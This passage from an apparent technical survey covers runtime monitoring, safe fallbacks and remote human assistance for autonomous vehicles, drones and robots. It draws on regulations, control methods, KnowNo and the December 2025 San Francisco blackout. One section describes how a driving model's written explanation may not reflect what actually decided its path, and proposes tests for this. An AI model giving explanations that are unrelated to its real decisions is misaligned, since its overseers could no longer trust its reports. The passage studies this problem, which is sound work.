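In the systems above, a language model monitors a separate driving or flying system. Some developers instead build the reasoning into the driving model. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a vision-language-action model from NVIDIA that takes images from several cameras, writes a short explanation and then plans the car's path for about the next six seconds. NVIDIA trained the model on explanations that link something visible in the scene to a specific driving decision. The paper criticizes earlier datasets for vague advice to be cautious and for explanations that refer to later events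 in the video that the car could not have seen yet.

NVIDIA reports that its model planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases than its own baseline, a version that only planned paths. In simulation, the car left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. The model took 99 milliseconds to respond in road tests, so a car at 60 km/h would travel less than 2 m before it had a new plan. All these figures come from NVIDIA's own measurements.

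Waymo's collection of rare scenes gives some independent evidence on this type of model, because people at Waymo graded the reference paths. The model with the highest published score writes out its reasoning, but the much simpler GGDriver scores only 0.025 points lower on a ten-point scale, so the result is weak evidence that written reasoning is what helps in rare scenes.

### Invented hazards, missed hazards and wrong reasons

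General-purpose models have both raised false alarms and missed misleading situations. In Elhafsi and colleagues' tests, the language model flagged one scene because a building by the road could block the view. In another scene, it called a stop sign on a billboard normal because the car "should be able to recognize and obey stop signs". Both verdicts flipped when the researchers reordered the list of objects describing each scene. The model's explanations also tended to copy the examples in the prompt. Without examples, its answers were more original but less relevant to driving.

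Giving the model the image instead of the written list doesn't remove the problem. *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025) shows GPT-4o failing on the same two types of anomaly. The model classified a stop sign on a billboard as normal and described it as a useful safety reminder. It flagged one truck carrying a traffic light, but only because the truck was out of line with the lane, and classified another such truck as normal without mentioning the light. These are selected failures and don't show how often GPT-4o was wrong. The paper suggests that training on driving tasks or putting better examples in the prompt might help.

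Asking a model to write out its reasoning reduces some of these errors. In the air-taxi test, it raised the share of dangerous anomalies that GPT-4 caught from 65% to 89%, although false alarms rose from 6% to 10%. For GPT-3.5, it cut false alarms from 54% to 28% but lowered the catch rate from 97% to 82%. Current models are much more capable than any of these, so the error rates are probably out of date. A better model would still depend on the information it gets from the sensors and the object detector.

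Flagging the truck would count as a success in most of these tests, even though GPT-4o gave the wrong reason. The reason matters on the road because a car that attributes the problem to the truck's position might give it more room but still obey the truck's traffic lights.

A driving model's explanation may also have little to do with its path. *Alpamayo-R1* plans the path from both the images and the written reasoning, so the reasoning could in principle have no effect. NVIDIA used reinforcement learning to make the reasoning and path agree, and reports that their consistency improved by 37%. It also reports a 45% improvement in the quality of the reasoning, but a large reasoning model judged that quality, and feedback from such a model was part of the training. Even an explanation that matches the path may not have influenced it, since a model could brake because of the image and write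 a matching explanation that played no part in the decision. A more direct test would be to replace the explanation with one from a different scene and see whether the path changes, much as Liu and colleagues gave ReAP's predictor the actions from a different rollout.

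## How is a safe fallback kept ready?

An alarm from a runtime monitor is useful only if the robot still has something safe to do. A car that enters fog too fast can't brake in time once a stopped truck comes into view. The robot therefore has to keep a fallback available at all times.

### When a fallback begins

The car industry takes its definitions from SAE J3016, a classification of driving automation by the engineering association SAE International. In the 2021 edition, fallback is the response to a failure that affects driving, or to the vehicle leaving its operational design domain. A person can respond by taking over the driving or bringing the car to a minimal risk condition, or the driving system can bring it to that condition itself. A Level 3 system can rely on a person in the car who is ready to take over, but a Level 4 system, such as a robotaxi, can't. SAE distinguishes fallback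 from a "failure mitigation strategy", which is a controlled stop in the car's path for when a Level 3 driver never responds or an event disables the driving system completely.

A corner case may involve neither a failure nor an exit from the domain. The truck carrying switched-off traffic lights can appear on a dry road in a mapped city while every component works. The EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), have a similar gap. They require a stop at the limits of the domain and after failures that prevent the system from driving. In critical scenarios, which include edge cases, they require the car to keep driving safely, for example by emergency braking, but only if the scenario is reasonably foreseeable. For scenarios that aren't, the developer has to decide whether a monitor's alarm should trigger a stop.

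### From slowing down to stopping in lane

A full stop is one of several possible responses. The EU regulation's term "control strategy" also covers temporary restrictions, such as a lower maximum speed. The table orders a car's main responses by how much they disrupt the trip, with illustrative examples.

| Response | Example of a reason | What must still work |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Rain shortens the camera's range | All driving functions |
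| Restrict manoeuvres | A side radar fails, so the car stops changing lanes | Everything the remaining manoeuvres need |
| Pull over | One of two computers fails | Perception, planning and steering until the car reaches the shoulder |
| Stop in lane | The car can no longer tell what is around it | Brakes, and enough steering to stay in lane |

The hard shoulder is usually a better place to stop than a traffic lane, but the car must drive further to reach it and may have to cross another lane. If the fault is in perception, that lane change could be more dangerous than stopping at once. Stopping in lane needs the least equipment, but it exposes the car to traffic from behind and can block other people. A developer therefore can't choose a single response in advance and use it for every fault.

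### What the rules require of the stop

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself in its lane while a driver stays in the seat. It applies only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. The original text limited the speed to 60 km/h, and the 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h. When the system can't continue, it asks the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the system has to perform a "minimum risk manoeuvre". The car can stop in places such as an emergency lane, the hard shoulder, the slowest lane or its own lane.

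The EU regulation covers vehicles that have no driver to take over. As a fallback, they must stop in the safest possible place, given the traffic and the road, and aim to brake at no more than 4.0 m/s². They may brake harder after a severe failure. If the brakes or steering are damaged, the manoeuvre must account for what still works. Passengers must also have a way to request a stop. The vehicle can leave this stopped state, called the minimal risk condition, only when its own checks or a human operator confirm that the cause has gone.

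*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added rules for cars that park themselves at speeds of up to 30 km/h. Such a car must go directly to the minimal risk condition if it recognises misuse or damage to itself. But if a positioning error only makes it appear to have left its domain, it can continue as soon as it has confirmed its position, which makes this kind of false alarm less disruptive.

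A broader UN regulation on automated driving, No. 185, is not yet in force. The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The United Nations (2026) then sent governments a formal notice dated 30 July. The regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object within six months, so it could take effect at the end of January 2027. The secretary of the UN working party that drafted it also expects it to take effect in January, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

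The draft relies more on a manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring in service than on pass-or-fail tests, according to meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). An amendment listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with fallback to a "mitigated risk condition", a more modest term. The regulation sets out when a car has to reach this condition, but not how or where. Under proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the car should come to a full stop with the parking brake on. The guidance's examples range from stopping in lane to leaving the highway or driving to the nearest parking spot.

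SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) corrects a passage in the draft UN documents that held some features to a lower standard than others. It proposes that all features should aim for a safe, lawful stopping place after leaving their domain, whether or not they rely on a person as a fallback. SAE's *ADS* (2026) addresses the duty to report a failure to reach the mitigated risk condition. It notes that no report is required under this heading if the car reaches the condition in an "unsafe place", a term the regulation doesn't define. A robotaxi that stopped on a railway crossing could therefore count as a success in these statistics.

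China's standard, GB 44721:2026, is more specific about where a car must stop. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it requires a Level 3 car to try to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic, and to stop in its lane only if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. A Level 4 car must stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its lane, depending on how severe the failure is. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

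These rules leave most of the engineering to the manufacturer, who has to make sure the car can still stop when it needs to. Three designs address this problem, and engineers can combine them.

### A trusted controller in reserve

*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Lui Sha, 2001) explains the Simplex design. A complex controller normally runs the robot, a simple controller is kept ready to replace it, and a switch chooses between them. Engineers can't prove that the complex controller is safe, but Simplex only requires proofs for the simple controller and the switch.

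The switch needs to know the recovery region, which is the set of states from which the simple controller can still keep the robot safe. For a robot whose motion is roughly linear near its target state, engineers can describe this region with an ellipsoid:

$$x^\top P x \le 1$$

Here $x$ is the robot's deviation from its target in position, speed and so on. Engineers choose the matrix $P$ so that the ellipsoid contains no unsafe state and the left-hand side always falls while the simple controller is running. If the robot switches to that controller while $x$ is inside the ellipsoid, $x$ stays inside.

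For a drone flying towards a wall, the recovery region depends mainly on braking distance. The simple controller can brake at 4 m/s², so from a speed $v$ it needs $v^2/8$ metres to stop. The switch chooses a controller every 0.1 seconds. Because the complex controller could behave wrongly, the switch has to allow for the drone accelerating towards the wall at 4 m/s² until the next choice.

At 8 m/s and 10 m from the wall, the drone could reach 8.4 m/s within 0.1 seconds, with 9.18 m left. It would then need 8.82 m to stop, so the complex controller can keep flying. If the drone has accelerated to 8.4 m/s by the next decision, another 0.1 seconds could bring it to 8.8 m/s with 8.32 m left, and it would need 9.68 m to stop. The switch therefore hands over to the fallback at 8.4 m/s, while the drone still has 36 cm more than it needs to stop.

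After a handover, the complex controller shouldn't take over again as soon as the drone is back inside the boundary, or the two controllers could alternate many times a second. Developers usually require the drone to be farther inside the boundary first.

Engineers also call this approach runtime assurance. The US Air Force has used a similar system in its F-16s since 2014, with the human pilot as the untrusted controller. The system continuously computes whether the aircraft could still avoid the ground, and if the pilot waits too long, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. A fighter can nearly always escape upwards, but in dense traffic, a car controller simple enough to verify may do little more than brake in its lane.

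### Plans that end in a verified stop

Fail-safe planning avoids a fixed switching boundary by checking each new plan against the current traffic. In *Fail-Safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* (2020), Christian Pek and Matthias Althoff describe a verifier that works alongside the car's ordinary planner. In each planning cycle:

1. The planner proposes a path for the next few seconds.
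2. The verifier computes every place that other road users could reach during that time, given limits on their speed and acceleration and the traffic rules.
3. It looks for an emergency manoeuvre that branches off the proposed path and brings the car to a safe standstill.
4. If it finds one in time, the car accepts the new path up to the branching point. Otherwise, the car continues with its last accepted path and carries out the stop at the end of it.

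The path and the stop are safe if the space $E(t)$ that the car occupies never overlaps the space $O(t)$ that others could occupy:

$$E(t) \cap O(t) = \varnothing \quad \text{for all times } t \text{ until the car has stopped}$$

If a pedestrian can walk at up to 2 m/s in any direction, $O(t)$ includes a disc with a radius of 2 m after one second and 6 m after three, so the verifier doesn't need to predict the pedestrian's path.

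The car is safe at the start because it is standing still. After that, it always has a verified way to stop, either a new one or the previous one, so it still has a fallback if the planner crashes or produces an unusable plan. AESOP, the drone system with two language models, keeps its escape paths ready on the same principle.

*Using Online Verification to Prevent Autonomous Vehicles from Causing Accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) tested the method on critical situations recorded in city traffic. The car followed only safe paths, even when its planner ignored all other traffic. "Safe" here has a legal meaning, which is that the car never causes an accident as long as everyone else obeys the traffic rules. The guarantee would still hold if the car stopped lawfully and an inattentive driver hit it from behind.

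### Limiting each command

A control barrier function works on individual commands, such as how hard to accelerate. Engineers define a safety margin $h$ that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the boundary. Before each command $u$ takes effect, a filter checks that

$$\dot{h}(x, u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

where $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which the margin changes. In words, the margin may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what is left. When nothing is left, it may not shrink at all. If the requested command breaks this rule, the filter replaces it with the closest command that doesn't. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* how to compute that command quickly enough for use in a control loop.

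For a car approaching a stationary obstacle at a distance $d$, the margin can be the distance left over after hard braking at 6 m/s²:

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2 \times 6}$$

At 15 m/s, the car needs 18.75 m to brake. If $\alpha$ is 1 per second, the filter lets the car hold its speed until the obstacle is 33.75 m away. At 30 m, the margin is 11.25 m and the car has to brake at 1.5 m/s² or more. If it is still travelling at 15 m/s when the margin reaches zero, it has to brake at the full 6 m/s². A larger $\alpha$ delays the filter's intervention but makes the later braking more abrupt.

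Choosing the margin is the difficult part. If engineers ignored braking distance and used only the distance to the obstacle, the rule would let a fast car get too close to stop in time. Finding a valid margin is much harder for a robot arm with seven joints or a car among several moving vehicles.

### The last moment to brake

All three designs are meant to keep the robot in states from which it can still reach safety. Once it leaves those states, a better controller can't help, so the switch, verifier or filter has to act while braking would still work.

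With a reaction delay $t_d$ and constant braking $a$, a car travelling at speed $v$ needs a stopping distance of

$$d = v\,t_d + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

With a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², a car at 15 m/s (54 km/h) travels 7.5 m before it brakes and 18.75 m while braking, or about 26 m in total. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), it travels 15 m and then 75 m, or 90 m in total. Doubling the speed more than triples the stopping distance. The table also includes two weaker levels of braking. The middle level is the EU's target for a minimal risk manoeuvre, and the weakest could be all that a slippery road allows.

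| Speed | Braking at 6 m/s² | Braking at 4 m/s² | Braking at 2 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | 26 m | 36 m | 64 m |
| 30 m/s | 90 m | 128 m | 240 m |

Detection range therefore limits safe speed. If a car can reliably detect a stationary obstacle only 50 m ahead, it shouldn't exceed 21.7 m/s (78 km/h), even on a road where it can brake at 6 m/s². UN Regulation 157 requires the system to choose its maximum speed according to what its sensors can do in the current conditions, and the regulation's definition of detection range allows for sensors that get worse with age.

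A late alarm uses up the same distance. If a monitor takes an extra half-second to confirm an obstacle 90 m ahead of a car at 30 m/s, the car has only 60 m left to brake and hits the obstacle at about 13 m/s (48 km/h). A slower monitor can still be the better choice if it is much more accurate, but the car then has to drive more slowly.

### When stopping is not safe

Cars have an advantage over many other robots because a stopped car needs no further control. A drone has to keep flying until it has landed, so common fallbacks are to hover, return to its starting point or land where it is. Returning needs a position signal and enough battery, while landing needs clear ground below. FORTRESS prepares for landing by storing the coordinates of empty roofs during normal flight.

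A drone also has a last moment when it can turn back and still reach base. At an airspeed of 10 m/s in still air, a drone 3 km from base needs five minutes to return. If it uses 4% of its battery per minute, the trip takes 20%, so 30% is enough. Against a headwind of 5 m/s, the same trip takes ten minutes and 40% of the battery, so a drone with 30% left would come down 750 m short. A fixed battery threshold for turning back is reliable only if it allows for the worst wind.

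In its fallback, called safe mode, a spacecraft turns any solar panels towards the Sun, switches off equipment it doesn't need and waits for instructions. NASA's New Horizons entered safe mode ten days before it flew past Pluto in July 2015. Although a message and its reply took about nine hours, engineers recovered the spacecraft in time for the flyby. But if safe mode interrupts the engine burn that should put a spacecraft into orbit around a planet, the spacecraft may fly past and lose its mission. Engineers therefore often program spacecraft to continue such a burn through faults that would normally trigger safe mode.

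For a walking robot, freezing can mean falling. Industrial machines have several kinds of emergency stop, and the simplest cuts the power at once. A robot arm with good brakes will stay where it is, but a two-legged robot will collapse, possibly onto the person who pressed the button. To stop safely in mid-stride, it has to take at least one more step. In a simplified model with light legs and a centre of mass at a constant height $z$, the robot can come to rest if it places its foot at

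$$x_{\text{foot}} = x + v\sqrt{\frac{z}{g}}$$

where $x$ and $v$ are the position and speed of its centre of mass and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. With $z = 0.9$ m and $v = 1$ m/s, the foot has to land 30 cm ahead of the centre of mass. At 2 m/s it has to land 61 cm ahead, which may be further than the robot can step. This distance plays the same part as a car's stopping distance. It also means that the fallback needs working balance control and a view of the ground, so it can't be as simple as a brake. A four-legged robot has an easier option, because it can often lower its body to the floor.

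### What the guarantees assume

A corner case may break the assumptions used to prove that a robot can stop. Sinha and colleagues think safety guarantees are virtually impossible to prove without restrictive assumptions, because designers generally can't identify everything in a robot's surroundings that affects its learned components.

Friction is the easiest assumption to quantify. In the example above, a car at 15 m/s with a clear view of 26 m has a verified stop if it can brake at 6 m/s². If wet leaves reduce that to 2 m/s², the car hits the obstacle at about 12 m/s (44 km/h), even though the verifier accepted the plan and the software carried it out correctly, braking as soon as possible.

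Sensing errors are worse because a verifier, like a planner, relies on the perception module's output. If the module misses a pedestrian, $O(t)$ doesn't include her, and the verifier can approve a path straight through her. The guarantee covers planning errors, and it extends to perception only if the module's output includes everything that matters.

A verifier's model of other road users may need to include animals, because the maximum speed assumed for a pedestrian is far too low for a deer. A similar issue came up at a UN working-party meeting in May 2026. GlobalAutoRegs reports that an expert from Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the draft regulation's definition of other road users. The draft already lists animal behaviours in an annex, in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists. Some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the group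 postponed the question.

### Caution, separate sensors and learned bounds

Developers can make the assumptions more cautious. With a detection range of 50 m, the original assumption limits the car to 21.7 m/s. If developers assume the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it has to stay below 18 m/s, and if they assume only 2 m/s², it has to stay below 13 m/s. They can also allow for road users that the car can't see. *Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2021) includes possible traffic in hidden areas, which is one way to deal with the child behind the parked car.

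A car that always keeps a safe fallback ready has to drive more slowly. If a child could step out 8 m ahead, a car with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s² can drive at no more than 26 km/h. At 4 m, the limit is 16 km/h, or 11 km/h on a slippery road. Few passengers would accept that on every street with parked cars. Pek and Althoff report that their method didn't make the car overly cautious in dense city traffic, but it depends on other people obeying the rules. Dropping that assumption would make the guarantee stronger but slow the car down.

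A separate sensing channel protects against some of the errors that wider assumptions can't cover. It could use radar and lidar to check only whether something solid is in the path, not what it is. If the main system misses one obstacle in 1,000, the separate channel misses one in 100, and their errors are independent, together they would miss one obstacle in 100,000. But if heavy rain caused half of the main system's misses and always made the other channel fail too, together they would still miss about one in 2,000. The benefit depends much more on whether the two channels fail in the same conditions than on how accurate each is.

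A robot can also learn the bounds from its own experience. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2019) tests this on a quadrotor drone. The drone estimates from its flight data how strongly wind and modelling errors disturb it, and uses that estimate to compute where it can fly safely. In calm air, it can therefore fly more freely than it could with a bound set for the worst possible gust. If its motion stops matching the estimate, it relies less on the learned bound and flies more cautiously.

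A learned bound, like a threshold set by conformal calibration, holds only while new conditions resemble those it was learned from. Friction is a particular problem for cars, because a car can measure a road's grip well only when its tyres are close to slipping. It may drive for hours without braking that hard, so its first good measurement of an icy patch could come during an emergency stop.

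## When should a robot ask a person for help?

A fallback can leave a robot safe but stuck. A robotaxi that stops at an unexpected road closure holds up its passenger and any drivers behind it. Companies therefore employ people who view the scene remotely and help the robot continue.

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. Six replied that their staff only provide remote assistance and don't drive the vehicles. Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless trucks don't accept remote steering, braking or acceleration. The seventh company, Tesla, allows remote driving as a last resort.

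### One request, from question to decision

Waymo's letter to Markey, dated 17 February 2026, describes what happens when one of its cars meets an ambiguous situation:

1. The car sends a request. It may do this even when it could confidently proceed, as an extra check.
2. Software assigns the request to a free helper with the right certification. Some requests only need a check on whether the cabin is clean, while others need a path around an obstacle.
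3. The car keeps driving or waiting under its own control, and usually resolves the question before the helper answers.
4. If an answer arrives, the car compares it with what its sensors now show, and can accept, delay or reject it. In one of Waymo's examples, a car put off taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.
5. The helper returns to the pool and takes the next request, which may come from another city.

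Waymo says its helpers answer requests in "a matter of seconds" on average. It had about 70 helpers on duty at any time for a fleet of over 3,000 cars. It also has a tool that lets a specially trained helper move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, with the steering held at fixed angles. This comes close to remote driving, but Waymo said nobody had used the tool outside training.

According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, none of the seven companies disclosed how often their cars ask for help or how often the advice changes what the cars do. Motional came closest, reporting that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. That suggests its cars have become better at passing such obstacles, but these shares don't show whether the total number of requests fell.

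### Remote driving at Tesla

In a reply dated 26 March 2026, Tesla says helpers can advise the car, change its path or nudge it a short distance. If everything else fails, they can take direct control, but only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less. They can then drive it at up to 10 mph.

The speed limit partly makes up for the communication delay. If video takes 0.25 seconds to reach the helper and the command takes another 0.25 seconds to return, a car at 10 mph travels 2.2 m during the delay, not counting the helper's reaction time. At 60 km/h, it would travel 8.3 m.

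Tesla has told the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, about five collisions that happened during remote driving. The details below come from UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, which summarises Electrek's reading of the regulator's data.

| Date | City | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | A kerb and a metal fence | 8 mph |
| January 2026 | Austin | A construction barrier | 9 mph |
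| May 2026 | Houston | A tree stump | Not given |
| August 2026 | Dallas | A parked SUV | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026 | Austin | A dumpster | 1 mph |

All five cars hit something stationary, and the four known speeds were within Tesla's limit. The limit makes such collisions less severe, but it doesn't give the remote driver a better view of a fence or a tree stump. The collision rate can't be calculated because Tesla doesn't disclose how often its staff take control. They take control only when a car is already stuck, often in a tight space, so even a skilled remote driver might have more collisions per mile than an ordinary driver.

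Markey had asked each company to describe crashes in which remote assistance played a part. Tesla didn't answer that question in its letter, although two of the five collisions had already happened by then. It said that answering the remaining questions would reveal trade secrets.

### KnowNo: ask if more than one option remains

A robot should ask for help when acting alone is likely to cost more than asking. If $p$ is the chance that its own choice is wrong, $C_{\text{wrong}}$ the cost of a mistake and $C_{\text{ask}}$ the cost of a question, and the person would answer correctly, the condition is

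$$p\,C_{\text{wrong}} > C_{\text{ask}}$$

Suppose a household robot's mistake takes half an hour to clean up and a question takes a minute of someone's time. If the chance of a mistake is 10%, acting alone leads to an average of three minutes of cleaning, so the robot should ask. If the chance is 2%, the average cleaning time is 36 seconds, so the robot should act without asking. The chance of a mistake is hard to estimate because a model's own confidence is unreliable.

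KnowNo, which Ren, Dixit and colleagues introduced in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), avoids relying on the model's confidence as it stands. A language model proposes several next steps for a robot and gives each option $y$ a probability $f(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the instruction and the scene. Developers then use conformal calibration on tasks for which they know the right option. For each task they compute one minus the probability of that option, and they take a high value $\hat{q}$ from the ranked results. In a new task, the robot keeps the options

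$$\{\,y : f(y \mid x) \ge 1 - \hat{q}\,\}$$

If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks.

With 39 calibration tasks and a target of 85%, $\hat{q}$ is the 34th smallest value. If that value is 0.7, the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 0.3. Suppose someone asks it to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.38, both remain and the robot asks which to use. If the instruction mentions the plastic bowl and the probabilities are 0.94 and 0.03, only the plastic bowl remains and the robot goes ahead.

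The remaining options include the right one in at least 85% of tasks on average, provided new tasks resemble the calibration tasks. If people answer correctly, the robot chooses the right step at least that often. For tasks with several steps, KnowNo calibrates on the whole sequence. The guarantee doesn't limit the number of questions. A poor model often gives the right option a low probability. This lowers the cut-off, so more options remain and the robot asks more often.

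Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on simulated and real robot arms and on a mobile robot in a kitchen, using instructions that were ambiguous about places, numbers or objects. They report that it reached the success levels they had set, with 10–24% less human help than the methods they compared it with. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) later added a first step in which the language model retrieves written reasoning about similar tasks, to reduce needless questions.

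KnowNo works from a written description of the scene. If the camera software labels the metal bowl as plastic, only one option may remain, and the robot will then put the metal bowl in the microwave without asking. Koopman considers knowing when to ask a huge technical challenge for robotaxis that is far from solved.

A robot could also ask whenever a separate runtime monitor raises an alarm, but false alarms take up people's time. If 1,000 cars each had one false alarm an hour, and each alarm took a minute to answer, the false alarms alone would keep about 17 helpers busy.

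### How many helpers a fleet needs

The average number of busy helpers is the number of requests per minute multiplied by the minutes each request takes. If 1,000 cars each ask for help once every two hours, they send about 8.3 requests a minute. If each answer takes one minute, about eight helpers are busy on average. The company needs extra helpers to cover random peaks, but a shared pool works well as long as the cars run into trouble independently.

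Now suppose an event makes every car ask for help once every five minutes. The fleet sends 200 requests a minute and needs 200 helpers. If the company has only 70 helpers, they can answer 70 requests a minute, so each car gets help about every 14 minutes. It drives for four of those minutes, spends one being helped and waits for more than nine. At any moment, about 650 of the 1,000 cars are waiting.

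For a drone company, the problem would be battery life. A drone that hovered for nine minutes while waiting for advice would use 36% of a full charge, at the 4% per minute in an earlier example. It would have to land before anyone answered.

A company can prepare for such an event by having more people on call or by making its cars ask for help less often. If the cars in the example asked only once every 20 minutes, 50 helpers would be enough. But asking less often is safe only if the cars can handle the situations they no longer ask about.

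### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo had planned for this corner case. According to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages.

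The cars worked well at first. A Waymo manager told a city hearing in March 2026 that more of them reached dark junctions and requested confirmation as the blackout continued into the evening, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Helpers took longer to reply, and some cars waited at junctions, adding to the congestion. In some places robotaxis blocked one another. Stanford CIS pointed out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each request separately.

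Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. The company reported 1,593 stoppages in the affected area to its state regulator, and told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 of its cars had entered the area between noon and 11 p.m. That is about two stoppages per car. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this figure appears to count stoppages rather than cars. The authority also reports that people had to retrieve Waymo cars manually at least 63 times.

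The telephone line for emergency services was overloaded too. City staff called it 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo let trips in progress continue so that passengers could reach their destinations, and it relied on repair estimates that proved too optimistic. It eventually suspended the service, told the cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in groups.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The evidence mostly supports him, since the cars had a workable rule for dark signals and usually followed it. But the software also determined when the cars asked for confirmation, and Waymo had designed that behaviour for a smaller fleet. Asking for confirmation is sensible for one car at one broken signal, but it can stop hundreds of cars if they all ask at once.

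Waymo's main change was to tell its cars when there is a regional outage. With this information, cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", the same manager says in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). The company also gave its hotline staff more training and began to sort problems by urgency. It told the hearing that it can add helpers as demand rises, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). But it wouldn't disclose the ratio of helpers to cars, how long the stopped cars had blocked traffic, or when it would have more capacity.

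The outage message should prevent the same queue from forming in the next blackout, but it also removes a human check at thousands of junctions. Waymo hasn't published how often helpers used to stop a car from making a mistake, so it's unclear whether removing the check makes the cars less safe. The message also addresses only one cause of simultaneous requests. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman says regulators should now demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake. An earthquake could block roads in ways that no map shows and damage the phone network, making it harder for cars to reach a helper when they need one more often.

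### Advice or safety function?

In his 2026 essay on edge cases, Koopman argues that robotaxi companies have in effect given up on training their cars for every rare case and rely on people for the rest. He doesn't object, but he wants companies to treat remote assistance as part of what makes the service safe. This works only if the car requests help when it needs it, the helper understands the scene and has enough time and control to resolve the problem, and the company keeps dangerous mistakes by helpers rare.

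The companies say their vehicles are safe without the helpers. Aurora requires that a truck's safety not depend on getting an answer, because the truck can make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo says its requests for help aren't meant for avoiding collisions, which the car handles itself. All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, according to his office's report.

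This last assurance is only partly convincing. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there. But in Koopman's example, a car asks whether a traffic light is red because it can't tell, so it has no good way to recognise a wrong answer. Something similar has happened on the road. According to Markey's office, US accident investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a helper.

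The companies' argument is stronger on communication delays. Their average one-way delays range from about 0.1 to 0.3 seconds, and May Mobility's worst case is 0.5 seconds. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 0.3 seconds can make remote driving dangerous, but knows of no comparable limit for remote assistance. For a stationary car, the communication delay matters much less than the time a person needs to answer. A pedestrian can walk 14 m in ten seconds, so the car has to check the scene again before it follows the advice.

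If the connection fails, the companies generally have their cars pull over or stop safely. That works when a single car loses its signal. If the network failed across a whole district, hundreds of cars would need somewhere to stop at once, and those already stuck in a lane might stay there until somebody came to move them.

Helpers may also see too little of what happened before the request. Zoox shows them what the car's sensors detect and the car's planned actions. But Koopman notes that a live view may not show whether a person lying on the road tripped or was hit by the car, or whether the car passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile earlier. Reviewing what happened can take tens of seconds or longer. If a careful answer takes three minutes instead of one, the fleet in the staffing example needs 25 busy helpers on an ordinary day instead of eight.

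### California's SB 1246

California's governor signed SB 1246 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2028. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), applies to manufacturers of vehicles that operate without a human operator on board, including robotaxis with passengers. Its main terms are:

- Manufacturers must have enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions identified in their own planning and hazard analysis.
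- They must employ enough helpers to respond immediately to every request, unless a wider failure of the phone network, outside their control, cuts off the vehicle.
- Remote drivers must be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California.
- Manufacturers must immediately send a technician when a vehicle blocks traffic or an emergency official requests one. If a shared system fails across a fleet, they must also tell local authorities where the affected vehicles are.
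- Courts can impose penalties of up to $5,000 for each violation of the dispatch and notification rules, and up to $10,000 for each vehicle that obstructs emergency work for more than 30 minutes after an official requests a technician.

The law also keeps an existing rule that manufacturers must answer emergency services' calls within 30 seconds.

The staffing rule addresses what went wrong in San Francisco, but it lets each manufacturer decide how large a surge its communications must handle. A company that never considers a citywide blackout would plan for only a small surge. The rule's exception for phone networks also leaves much of the earthquake problem unaddressed.

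The law's binding text requires only remote drivers to be in the United States, although its introduction applies the requirement to people who give vehicles remote input. Waymo can therefore keep the half of its helpers who work in the Philippines. In *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*, Reason Foundation objected to an earlier draft because it imposed "arbitrary prescriptions" instead of performance requirements.

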